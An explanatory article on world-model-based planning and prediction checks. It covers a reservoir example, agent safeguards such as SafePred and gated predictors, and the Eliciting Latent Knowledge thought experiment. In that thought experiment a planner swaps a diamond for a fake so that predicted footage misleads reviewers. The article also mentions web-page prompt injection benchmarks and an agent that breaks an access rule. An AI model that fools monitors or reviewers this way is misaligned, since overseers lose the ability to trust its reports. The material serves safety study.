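# Safety guarantees for model-based forecasting and planning when the world model is incomplete

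## World models, interventions and what a model can leave out

A world model predicts how the state of an environment changes after a given action. Some AI systems use such a model to predict the results of several candidate actions, then carry out the one with the best predicted result. Control engineers have worked this way for decades, mostly with equations written by hand. More recently, neural networks have begun to learn models from video, robot logs or records of software use, in environments for which nobody could write down the equations.

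Model-based planning systems interest people who work on AI safety because engineers can examine and test the system's predictions before it acts on them. In some cases, a program can also prove that the system will never cause an outcome its designers have ruled out. Such a proof is a model-relative guarantee, which holds provided the real environment behaves as the world model allows. This condition is hard to ensure because every model of a complex environment is incomplete, meaning that it omits or misdescribes something that affects the outcomes of interest.

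### How a model-based system chooses an action

In a hypothetical example, a controller runs a reservoir whose level must stay at or below 10 m. Each hour it releases either nothing or enough water to lower the level by 0.5 m. According to its world model, inflow raises the level by at most 0.4 m an hour. The model omits an upstream dam whose releases can add 0.6 m an hour for up to three hours.

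The state of an environment is whatever about it, at a given moment, bears on what happens next. In the controller's model that is the water level and nothing else. The action is the choice between releasing and holding. The core of the model is a transition prediction, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state:

next level = current level + inflow − release

Inflow here may take any value from zero to 0.4 m. The research literature usually writes the same idea as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the state s and the action a. Feeding the predicted level back in as the new starting point, hour by hour, produces a rollout, a simulated sequence of future states. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) uses "trajectory" only for a sequence that the real environment produced. The distinction is useful because a controller can prevent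 flooding in every rollout and still allow a flood in the real environment.

A planner searches over sequences of actions and compares their rollouts against an objective, such as storing as much water as possible, and a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable (here, a level of at most 10 m at every hour). Many planners carry out only the first action of the best sequence, then measure the state again and replan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this replanning as a way to reduce the effect of prediction errors. It can only help with errors that show up in the measurements while there is still time to act. The result is a policy, a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation.

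The model and the planner are separate parts even when one program contains both. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the model descriptive and the planner normative, and warns that conflating them makes the source of a failure harder to identify. If the reservoir floods, the transition rule may have been wrong, or it may have been right while the objective gave stored water too much weight. In the second case, a better hydrological model would not fix the problem.

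A policy can choose actions without making an explicit prediction. For example, a network can learn to imitate recorded human operators, mapping gauge readings directly to gate settings. Robotics has a large family of such systems, called vision-language-action models, which the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) describes as mapping camera images and instructions directly to actions. Policies of this kind may work well, but they produce no prediction, such as a future water level, for anyone to check. In a mixed case, a policy trains on a world model's rollouts and then runs without the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that such a policy can keep the model's biases.

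The line between the two designs is less sharp than it looks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a policy able to reach a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment, and they gave an algorithm that extracts it. The algorithm presents the policy with either-or goals. A competent agent goes for whichever goal it is likelier to achieve, so its choices reveal the environment's transition probabilities. For a transition with true probability P, the extracted estimate is off by at most

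√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible one. Take n = 50 and δ = 0.1. For a transition with even odds, the bound is about 0.11. For a one-in-a-thousand transition it is about 0.007, almost seven times the probability itself, so a very capable agent may have learned nothing about that event. Rare events are often the ones that matter for safety. The proof also assumes a finite environment, fully visible to the agent, whose rules never change.

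### Plain forecasts and intervention queries

A barometer forecasts storms well. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the two go together without either causing the other, a standard case of a common cause in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Push the needle down by hand and the weather carries on as before. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) puts the barometer case in the notation of causal inference:

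P(weather | do(needle = y)) = P(weather)

The "do" means that somebody set the needle. In P(weather | needle = y), which has no "do", somebody only read the needle, and the reading gives information about the weather.

An intervention query is a question about what would happen if someone took a given action, whereas a plain forecast covers what will happen if things continue as before. Planners need answers to intervention queries, but a good forecasting record is weak evidence that a model can supply them. For example, years of barometer readings and weather records show that the needle and the weather are related, but fit equally well with either one driving the other. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states the general result that observational data do not fully determine the answers to intervention queries. For world models, the problem is most obvious with video. Zhu notes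 that a model trained on footage without a record of the actions behind it averages over whatever the people in the footage happened to do.

Recording the actions helps but may not be enough, because even a free, deliberate act can be correlated with an outcome it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and then sets a barometer's needle to match. An intervention in the strict sense must be independent of the other causes of the outcome, and must affect the outcome only through the thing it changes. Logged human decisions often don't meet these conditions, because competent operators act on what they expect to happen.

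There is a little direct evidence that language models can be worse at predicting the effects of an intervention than at ordinary forecasting. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) forks a simulated world, makes a change in one copy, and scores a model's forecasts against what then happens there. In a pilot with Opus 4.5, the change was a switch of government to a republic, and the model's forecasts were much worse than its ordinary ones. Adding an "if" clause that changed nothing in the simulation left its accuracy about the same, so the wording of the question did not cause the drop. This was one pilot with one model, since superseded, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is now.

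### Kinds of incompleteness

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of planning with an incomplete model. Its household robot has a model of known objects, properties and action effects, but the environment may contain others. When the robot is asked for a heated chicken burger, its model may not include where the burger is, whether it is chicken, or how much time the microwave's "+" button adds. These gaps are omissions, but models can also be wrong about things they include, and for safety purposes it helps to distinguish six kinds of gap.

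The mildest error in a world model is a wrong parameter. For example, a model of a car's braking distance may have the right equation but use the friction of a dry road when the road is wet. A model has wrong dynamics when the equation itself is wrong. If a model assumes that braking distance grows in proportion to speed, engineers can tune it to fit town traffic quite well, but it will fail on a motorway because the distance grows with the square of the speed.

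A missing variable is a cause that the model does not represent. For example, a greenhouse model that predicts temperature from the heater and the outside air, with no term for sunshine, cannot be right on both bright and dull days, whatever its parameters. With hidden state, the model may well represent the variable, but the system cannot observe its value. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state of the machine but may print nothing informative on the screen. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot whose internal state no longer represents an obstacle hidden from view, so its model predicts a clear path.

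People and other AI systems respond to what an AI system does. For example, if a navigation app predicts that a side street will be quiet and sends every driver down it, the street becomes busy, and a prediction that was accurate before the app acted on it becomes wrong.

Last, a model's scope can be too narrow. A crop-spraying model that covers only the field may predict pests and yield correctly but omit a nearby river that the chemical runs into. Scope also includes operating conditions. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) considers a self-driving car that was validated under particular weather and sensing assumptions and must determine on the road whether they still hold.

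These kinds overlap in practice. The upstream dam is a missing variable in the reservoir controller's model. Engineers who did not know about the dam might respond to an unexplained surge by raising the model's maximum inflow, which treats the missing variable as a wrong parameter. If they added the dam to the model, its releases would be hidden state until someone installed a gauge or a telephone line. The dam's operators may also change their own schedule once they learn how the reservoir downstream behaves.

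### Randomness, ignorance and unknown gaps

A model that gives each face of a die a probability of one in six represents randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty. If the die might be loaded, a modeller can assign some probability to each way it could be loaded, and the model then also represents ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. More rolls reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. But if somebody is swapping the die between rolls, neither kind of uncertainty in the model accounts for it, because the model doesn't include that possibility.

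The reservoir model represents variability as a range of inflows. An engineer who doubts the 0.4 m maximum could also represent that doubt by allowing several maxima. Neither the range nor the alternative maxima account for the dam, and the model's own uncertainty estimates may not rise to reflect the omission. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that when a model has an unaccounted-for bias, widely used methods overestimate the randomness in the data and underestimate the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. In the reservoir example, these methods would tend to attribute surges from the dam to unusually noisy weather. *OPINE-World* (2026) observes that even when predictions clearly conflict with outcomes, uncertainty measured within a fixed representation does not by itself identify which missing property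 would explain the conflict.

Much depends on whether a gap is known. Xiao and colleagues have a language model write candidate facts into the robot's model, for example that pressing a certain button may turn on the kitchen light. Each fact starts with the value "unknown", and the planner can schedule an action to check it. This is a sensible way to handle known gaps, and the robot can revise the list after a failure, but at any moment the list contains only what the language model has proposed. A reservoir engineer who knows of the dam but lacks its timetable can plan for the worst, whereas an engineer who has never heard of the dam has an unknown gap and a model that looks complete. Unknown gaps are a worse problem for planning than for forecasting alone because of model exploitation, a planner's tendency to choose actions whose predicted results look good because the model is wrong about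 them.

### World models in use in 2026

The oldest kind of world model is still used. People write simulators from physical equations and symbolic models as lists of rules. In the symbolic model that Xiao and colleagues start from, the rule for picking up an object requires the robot to have an empty hand and be in the same place as the object, and the effect is that the robot holds it. Anyone can read such a rule and look for what it ignores, such as the object's weight. Wang and colleagues contrast physics simulators, which may come with explicit statements of where they are valid, with learned simulators, which carry assumptions about their data and about how far they generalize.

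Latent models learn to compress observations into a list of numbers and predict how that list changes. They are fast enough for a planner to run many rollouts, but they are hard to interpret. Compression also discards information. In Zhu's extreme example, a model that compresses every situation to the same constant predicts its own next state perfectly but is useless. A more realistic concern is that a model may discard a variable that isn't needed to predict reward but determines whether an action is safe.

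Video models predict what a camera would see. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes while users change the scene by typing. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists its limits: objects can shift or drift as a simulation runs on, interactions among several independent agents remain a research problem, and the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. These are again problems of hidden state, responding agents and misdescribed surroundings. Planning with video also takes a lot of computation because, as *LaLa-World* (2026) explains, the model has to synthesize the future in visual detail for each candidate sequence of actions.

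Language models can serve as world models for software. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained one on more than ten million recorded interactions in seven domains, including command lines, web pages and Android phones. Given the history so far and the next action, it predicts what the environment will return. In one example, an agent runs a Python script and the model predicts the full error report, including the line where memory runs out. One advantage of such predictions is that a person can read them before the command runs. These models typically leave things out because their input is incomplete. The true state of a large computer system may not fit into a prompt, and *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) warns that a fixed summary of it may omit the evidence on which the next state depends.

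## What checking predicted effects in a simulation reveals

Before it acts, a system that plans with a world model can show people what it expects to happen. Suppose the reservoir stands at 9.4 m and the controller proposes to hold all the water for an hour. Its model predicts a level between 9.4 and 9.8 m at the end of that hour, and the controller can send this range to an operator along with the proposal. If the gauge then reads 10.1 m, anyone who can read it can see that the prediction was wrong.

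Checking predictions provides a modest kind of transparency. An operator can check a predicted water level without knowing how the network produced it, which is easier than working out what the parts of the network compute. Predictions can also be checked against later events, unlike explanations given afterwards. If a controller floods a town and then outputs the explanation that it had expected dry weather, later events won't show whether that text describes the actual computation or merely sounds plausible. However, predictions don't reveal why the model made them. A sound hydrological model and a lucky guess can both give 9.4 to 9.8 m today and disagree badly in the next storm.

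### The checking procedure

The planner proposes a plan and the world model simulates it. A person or a program compares the simulated outcomes with the safety specification, then approves the plan or sends it back for revision. The system carries out an approved plan, and someone then scores the prediction against what happened.

Suppose the water level is 9.4 m and the controller proposes to hold water for two hours. The model's maximum inflow is 0.4 m an hour, so the level could reach 9.8 m after one hour and 10.2 m after two. That would break the 10 m limit, so the reviewer rejects the plan. The controller then proposes to hold water for one hour and release it in the next. The model's maximum level for this plan is 9.8 m after the first hour and 9.7 m after the second, so the reviewer approves it. During the first hour, the upstream dam that the model omits adds 0.6 m, ordinary inflow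 adds 0.1 m, and the level reaches 10.1 m.

The check stopped the two-hour hold without doing any harm. A veto in simulation is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The check could not stop the flood, because the reviewer was relying on a model that did not include the dam.

The stored prediction also helps engineers locate the fault afterwards. It gave a maximum of 9.8 m, so they can tell that the world model failed. If it had given 10.1 m and somebody had approved the plan anyway, the fault would lie in the specification or the review rather than in the model.

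A record of past scores can also expose a gap in the model before it causes damage. With the reservoir at 6 m, the same surge would have produced a reading of 6.7 m against a predicted maximum of 6.4 m, revealing the same gap without a flood. Runtime monitors make this comparison continuously while a system operates. But a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose the dam makes two three-hour releases in 1,000 hours. Inflow is at least 0.6 m in each of those six hours, which is outside the model's range, and within the range in the other 994. The model is then 99.4% accurate but has missed every dangerous hour. Past accuracy may also overstate future accuracy because of model exploitation.

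Finally, outsiders can dispute an assumption if they can read it. A farmer who lives below the dam needs no training in hydrology or machine learning to contradict the claim that inflow never exceeds 0.4 m an hour. This works less well for omissions than for false statements. The controller's documentation doesn't state that there is no dam upstream, so the farmer has to come across the document and notice that something is missing.

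### What the reviewer gets to see

All of this assumes that the reviewer can interpret the model's output. A reviewer can interpret a level in metres, or the output of the spatial models common in driving research, which predict where objects will be. For example, a reviewer can measure the predicted gap between a car and a cyclist. But as Wang and colleagues point out, such models depend on first detecting and tracking the objects. If the detector missed the cyclist, the prediction will leave the cyclist out too.

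People can inspect predicted images directly, but realism is poor evidence of accuracy. A generated video of a reservoir might show convincing ripples and the wrong amount of water. Latent models are harder to check because their predictions are lists of numbers. Engineers can train a decoder to turn the numbers back into pictures or quantities, but then they have to trust the decoder as well.

Some models predict even less. MuZero, a planning system from Google DeepMind, learns to predict rewards, the value of a position and promising moves, but never reconstructs what it observes. A reservoir model of this type might output a score of 0.93 for holding water and 0.88 for releasing it, which an operator cannot compare with a gauge reading. The score also combines the forecast with the objective, so if the decision turns out badly, nobody can tell from the score alone which was wrong.

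When the same network proposes actions and evaluates them, one error can make both the proposal and the check fail, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The controller's model omits the dam, so a program that used it to check the reservoir plans would approve every plan that is dangerous only because of the dam. A second model, built by another team from river maps, might well include the dam.

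### Whether people can use predicted states

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people without AI expertise can learn anything from an agent's expectations. Seventy people watched videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee in a game that resembles Minecraft. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed the robot's surroundings after its training, for example by moving an ingredient, and the participants had to work out what had changed. The recipes were odd (one ingredient was lava) so that participants could not guess the answers from common sense.

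Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it. Next to each snapshot, the 37 people in the treatment group also saw a generated image of the surroundings in which the robot would have chosen the right action. An ordinary world model can't produce such an image, because it predicts the consequences of a given state. Singh and colleagues trained a second model on the same data in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state from a later state and the action that led to it.

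Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a one-in-sixteen chance of being right. People who saw images of what the robot expected gave correct answers 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the 33 people without them. The images helped a lot when the researchers had moved an essential object (86% correct against 33%). When the researchers had removed an object that the recipe didn't need, most people missed the cause even with the images; ten of 37 got it right, compared with one of the 33 without them. The two groups took about the same time, and those with the images reported less mental effort.

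The treatment group also reported more trust in the agent, although both groups had watched the same robots fail at the same tasks. The images raised trust without any difference in reliability, so an operator who approves plans all day could accept a controller too readily because its predictions are clear.

The experiment is good evidence that predicted states help people diagnose a failure, but approving a plan in advance is a different and probably harder task. The participants knew that something had gone wrong and that a single change explained it, and the researchers had made the robots unusually brittle by training each one in a single fixed layout. A reservoir operator checking a predicted level of 9.8 m has no known failure to explain, and the level looks normal.

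### Correcting a model in words

A reviewer who spots a mistake needs a way to correct it. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, built a world model that people can correct by describing the environment. One of their examples is a household robot on a slippery floor. If all of the robot's policies come from one shared model, telling that model the floor is slippery should make the robot more careful with every object in the room. Without a shared model, somebody would have to retrain each policy separately. In the reservoir example, adding a sentence about the dam would raise the predicted maximum after an hour of holding from 9.8 to 10.4 m, and the reviewer would reject the plan that caused the flood.

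Models can have difficulty using a written description correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simple game on a ten-by-ten grid, in which a player fetches a message and delivers it while avoiding an enemy. A short manual describes the characters. For example, it might state that the plane has the message and is running away. In the hardest tests, the manual describes combinations that never occurred in training, such as a fleeing mage when every mage in the training games chased the player. When a model without the manual predicted that a game would end, it was right only 28% of the time. With the manual, a standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, reached 62%, and the researchers' design, which matches each description to a character before using it, reached 71%.

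In a simulated review of plans, an agent in an unfamiliar game could not act at first. It used its world model to imagine a plan, then received a description of the game and advice on actions. In the hardest setting, agents that could take in the description later earned three to four times the average reward of agents whose models could learn only from observations.

No human reviewers took part. The game's manuals replaced the descriptions reviewers would have written, and simulated experts gave the advice. The manuals were complete and accurate, which is an optimistic assumption about human feedback. If nobody tells the reservoir's operator about the dam, for example, the operator can't add it to the model.

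### Whether predictive checks make agents safer

The most direct evidence comes from AI agents that operate computers. An agent asked to get a project's code running might change the version of Python that the operating system relies on. The code then runs, but other programs break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system. A safeguard that checks only the current screen and the proposed action would probably allow the change, because it looks like a harmless upgrade.

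*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard against delayed harms of this kind. A language model serves as the world model. Given the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task and a list of safety policies, it predicts in ordinary words the action's immediate and longer-term effects. It also lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent uses the prediction to revise its plan and propose another action.

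With the safeguard, the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by computer-using agents. On WASP, which tests whether text planted on web pages can hijack an agent, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. Task success also rose, from 22.0% to 35.0% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP, although one would expect blocking actions to reduce it. When Chen and colleagues removed the longer-term prediction, results on tasks with delayed risks fell to almost exactly the same level as with no safeguard.

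SafePred's results call for some caution, partly because a language model judged whether the agent had complied. The agent already complied in 93.2% of the delayed-risk tasks with no safeguard, which left little room for improvement on the problem that motivated the design. The quality of the predictor also mattered a lot. With four of the six models tested as predictors, compliance on OS-Harm reached only 92% to 94%, and task success ranged from three points lower to two points higher than without a safeguard. SafePred also combines predictions with a gate, written feedback and replanning, so the overall results don't show how much of the gain came from the predictions.

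In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of predictions from the effect of the gate. They compared three arrangements: an agent with no predictions, an agent that could ask for a prediction and then do as it liked, and an agent whose actions had to pass a gate based on the prediction. Each of four models served as the agent and, by default, also made the predictions. One environment had digital office tasks and the other had simulated household tasks. Each cell in the table gives the results with no predictions, with optional predictions and with the gate, in that order. Safety adherence is a score out of 100 for how well the agent kept within limits on tools, resources and information. Safe success is the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed while passing the safety checks.

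| Acting model | Digital tasks: safety adherence | Digital tasks: completion | Household tasks: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

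The gate improved safety adherence on digital tasks by 2.7 to 10.1 points for all four models, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. In the household environment, it helped Gemini a great deal but made the other three somewhat worse. Optional predictions had no consistent effect in either environment.

The gate also multiplied the average number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) by about 6.3 on digital tasks and 3.2 on household tasks, because every rejected action requires a new proposal and a new prediction.

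#### Why optional predictions do so little

Access to a simulator can make agents perform worse even when its predictions are correct. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a simulator for games, navigation and robot manipulation that was an exact copy of the environment. Six of the nine did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Llama-4-Maverick consulted it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 consulted it in about a fifth of tasks and gained one percentage point. When the researchers made simulation compulsory before every action, average performance fell further on every type of task.

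Some agents misread the simulation's result, and others kept simulating and replanning without making progress, so tasks with more simulator calls tended to have worse outcomes. In separate tests with questions about images, agents often simulated only the answer they had already chosen and took a plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several rival hypotheses and comparing each with what the agent observes.

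Their tests measured task success rather than safety, and the models are now old. But the newer agents that Zhao and colleagues studied had similar problems. On household tasks, they used the predictor at most 16% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra never used it. On digital tasks, they used it more often and usually changed their next action afterward, but an unsafe action became a safe one in at most 20% of the recorded cases. One agent drafted a compliance report and consulted the predictor just before filing it. The predictor found no risk, the agent treated this as an endorsement and filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

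#### How far ahead the predictions hold

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models purely as predictors, on recordings of earlier runs. Each model received the history and a proposed action, then predicted whether that action, or a particular later one, would be risky. The test went up to six actions ahead on digital tasks and three on household tasks. Overall accuracy was often high, but recall, the share of risky actions that the model flagged, was often poor, and for several models it dropped sharply after the first step. When most actions are harmless, a predictor can miss many of the dangerous ones and still have high accuracy, as with the reservoir's 99.4%. Giving a model the full rules for the task could improve recall. Qwen-AgentWorld, the language model trained specifically to predict software environments, had comparatively steady recall when it predicted the risk of later actions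 directly instead of simulating each step in between.

The longer horizons were hard because the predictor is given only the agent's first action and must predict the later ones, a difficulty that has little to do with the environment. At later steps, an intervention query therefore becomes partly a forecast of the agent's behaviour. If a planner submitted its whole sequence of actions for review, the predictor would not need to make that forecast, and the planner might get better warnings than these figures suggest.

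#### When the predictions are corrupted

Deliberately corrupting the predictions produced the strangest results. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, replacing the gate's explanations with irrelevant text raised safety adherence from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. Four of the five corruptions changed only the feedback that the agent read and kept the verdict of risky or not risky, so the gate could still block dangerous actions. The explanations therefore helped this agent complete tasks, but the verdicts could still account for its safety, so the results don't show that the content of the predictions is irrelevant to safety. With Gemini, both safety and completion fell when the researchers removed, garbled or replaced the explanations.

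The remaining corruption reversed the verdicts as well. Qwen's safety adherence rose to 90.1, its highest score under any condition, but its completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of them and leaves the agent few chances to break rules. Safety scores for predictive checks are therefore nearly meaningless without completion scores.

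Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with actual outcomes, which they got by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety adherence from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved its completion, but made almost no difference to the safety of Qwen or GLM. Violations remained in every case, because an action that does no harm when tested can still lead to a harmful one later.

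Even a mandatory check can let a known hazard through. In one household task, the agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor's feedback was to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it proposed pouring again. This time the predictor identified the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour and the task failed its safety check. The log makes it easy to see that the threshold and the predictor's second judgement were at fault, and that the model wasn't missing anything relevant.

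### A correct prediction of a misleading picture

In the cases so far, either the prediction was wrong or a correct prediction was used poorly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a case where the prediction is correct and the reviewers follow the procedure, but the outcome is still bad. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment.

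"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a thought experiment in which an AI operates a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its world model takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the planner looks for actions whose footage they will like. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the reviewers can judge them only by the footage. In one sequence, the diamond disappears and a convincing fake takes its place. The model predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and the reviewers approve. When the sequence is carried out, the camera does show a diamond, so the prediction is scored as fully accurate.

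Something similar could happen at the reservoir if its gauge stood beside the release gate. Suppose opening the gate lowers the water around the gauge by 0.3 m. A true level of 10.2 m then gives a reading of 9.9 m. A model trained on the gauge's readings predicts 9.9 m and is scored as accurate, even though the reservoir is over its limit. The violation doesn't affect the score because the prediction is compared with the gauge reading rather than the true water level, which is what the specification limits.

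Adding a sensor solves the problem at the reservoir. A controller that can only open and close the gate cannot interfere with a second gauge placed away from it. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are a good idea, but don't want to depend on them. A capable enough planner with many possible actions might find a way around all the sensors at once, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. They also set an unusually strict standard, under which a single plausible failure rules out a method. An engineer protecting a particular machine could reasonably accept a less strict one.

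Another option is to carry out only plans that people can understand. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the risk, but they worry that somebody will use incomprehensible plans anyway if those turn out to work much better.

They would rather ask the model whether the diamond is still there. To predict the footage correctly, the model presumably has to represent the swap in its internal state. So one could train an additional component, called a reporter, to answer questions from that state, using situations simple enough for people to know the right answers.

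Two very different reporters would pass this training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the model's representation of the diamond into an answer. The other, the human simulator, answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The training examples are simple situations in which people believe the truth, so the two reporters agree on all of them. If the people who write the answers make any mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. When the planner swaps the diamond for a good fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own, would need to avoid the same failure if people were to rely on its answers about the effects of actions.

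Better training data reduces the problem without solving it. For example, a person could operate the building, try to fool other people, and then give the right answers from inside knowledge. Training on those answers would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the best-informed viewer possible, which would still fail once a plan relied on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could extend what people understand, but that might cost too much. In the extreme case, the most accurate predictor may have no concept that corresponds to a diamond, and somebody would have to work out which patterns in its state amount to one.

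In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives a counterexample to each of the main families of ideas. One attractive proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state barely changes. In the motivating example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. If the screen goes up a little faster on each attempt, the movement eventually fits between two frames and a viewer no longer notices it. The human simulator's answer then flips, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but completely changes the facts it represents, so an honest reporter's answer would also have to change abruptly.

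The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a different approach, which avoids having to interpret an answer. It uses examples in which the diamond really was there to find out why the model usually predicts a diamond on camera, which might be that light reflects off a stable object. For each new plan, one would then test whether the same reason explains the prediction. It would not if a fake had replaced the diamond, since the picture would stay the same only because somebody designed the fake to match. People could reject the plan without knowing how the trick worked. When the centre published the idea, it did not yet have an adequate definition of a reason inside a neural network, and it thought there was a good chance that finding such reasons would prove impossible.

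## How gaps in a model mislead forecasts and plans

An error that is too small to matter in a single prediction can become serious when a program uses that prediction to make the next one, or searches thousands of predictions for the most attractive one. Other errors appear only because somebody changes the environment directly or responds to a published forecast.

### Compounding errors

In a rollout, an error in one prediction carries over into the next. Suppose the model omits an underground spring that raises the reservoir by 0.02 m an hour. After one hour the predicted level is 0.02 m too low, which nobody would notice. After 24 hours it is 0.48 m too low, almost as much as the controller can release in an hour.

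In the reservoir these errors simply add up, since an extra centimetre of water now is still an extra centimetre an hour later. In other systems, each step multiplies the existing error by some factor L. For a broomstick balanced on a fingertip, L is above 1, because a slight lean soon becomes a larger one. For a tank with an overflow pipe it can be below 1, because the pipe carries away part of any excess. If each step also introduces a new error of at most ε, the total after H steps is at most

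ε(L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

With ε = 0.02 and H = 24, this comes to about 0.1 for L = 0.8 and about 7.9 for L = 1.2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a growth rate of this form, and some formal guarantees use similar bounds to limit the probability of failure. L depends mostly on the environment rather than the model. Consistent with this, *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) found that in simulated and real systems, the system's dynamics affected the size and shape of long-range errors more than the choice of data or training method did.

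A learned model trained only on real states has a further problem during a rollout. It must base later predictions on its own earlier ones, which are slightly wrong and may not resemble anything in its training data. Engineers can reduce this problem by training the model on its own rollouts.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how far ahead latent world models can guide a simulated robot arm. At moments taken from an expert's successful demonstrations, it compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The model simulated each sequence, and the score was how close the simulated states came to a target state from later in the demonstration. The expert's actions reliably beat at least 90% of the alternatives only when the target was five to ten steps ahead, depending on the model, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps.

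Much of the drop in success on distant targets came from the score, which rewards getting closer to the target even when a gripper first has to move away from it. Compounding error was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%. A predictor 81 times larger had the same range, but simulating all the way to the target extended it to at least twenty steps, even though errors had more chance to build up.

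Replanning from fresh observations also had a limited effect, raising success from 23% to 30% with five-step rollouts and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step rollouts. The five-step planner reached 76% when the researchers gave it intermediate targets five steps ahead, taken from an expert's run. A robot on a new task would have no expert's run to provide these targets.

### Model exploitation

Model exploitation can happen even when a model's errors are small on average. Suppose that during a storm the reservoir controller compares five release schedules and picks the one with the lowest predicted peak.

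| Release schedule | Predicted peak | Actual peak | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 m | 9.8 m | 0.2 m |
| B | 9.9 m | 9.9 m | 0 |
| C | 9.8 m | 10.1 m | 0.3 m |
| D | 10.1 m | 10.0 m | 0.1 m |
| E | 10.2 m | 10.2 m | 0 |

The model's errors average 0.12 m in size, and the overestimates and underestimates cancel out exactly. The controller picks schedule C, for which the model underestimates the water level by 0.30 m, two and a half times the average error. The reservoir floods, although schedules A and B would both have kept the water below the limit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as this kind of value inversion, in which one option scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

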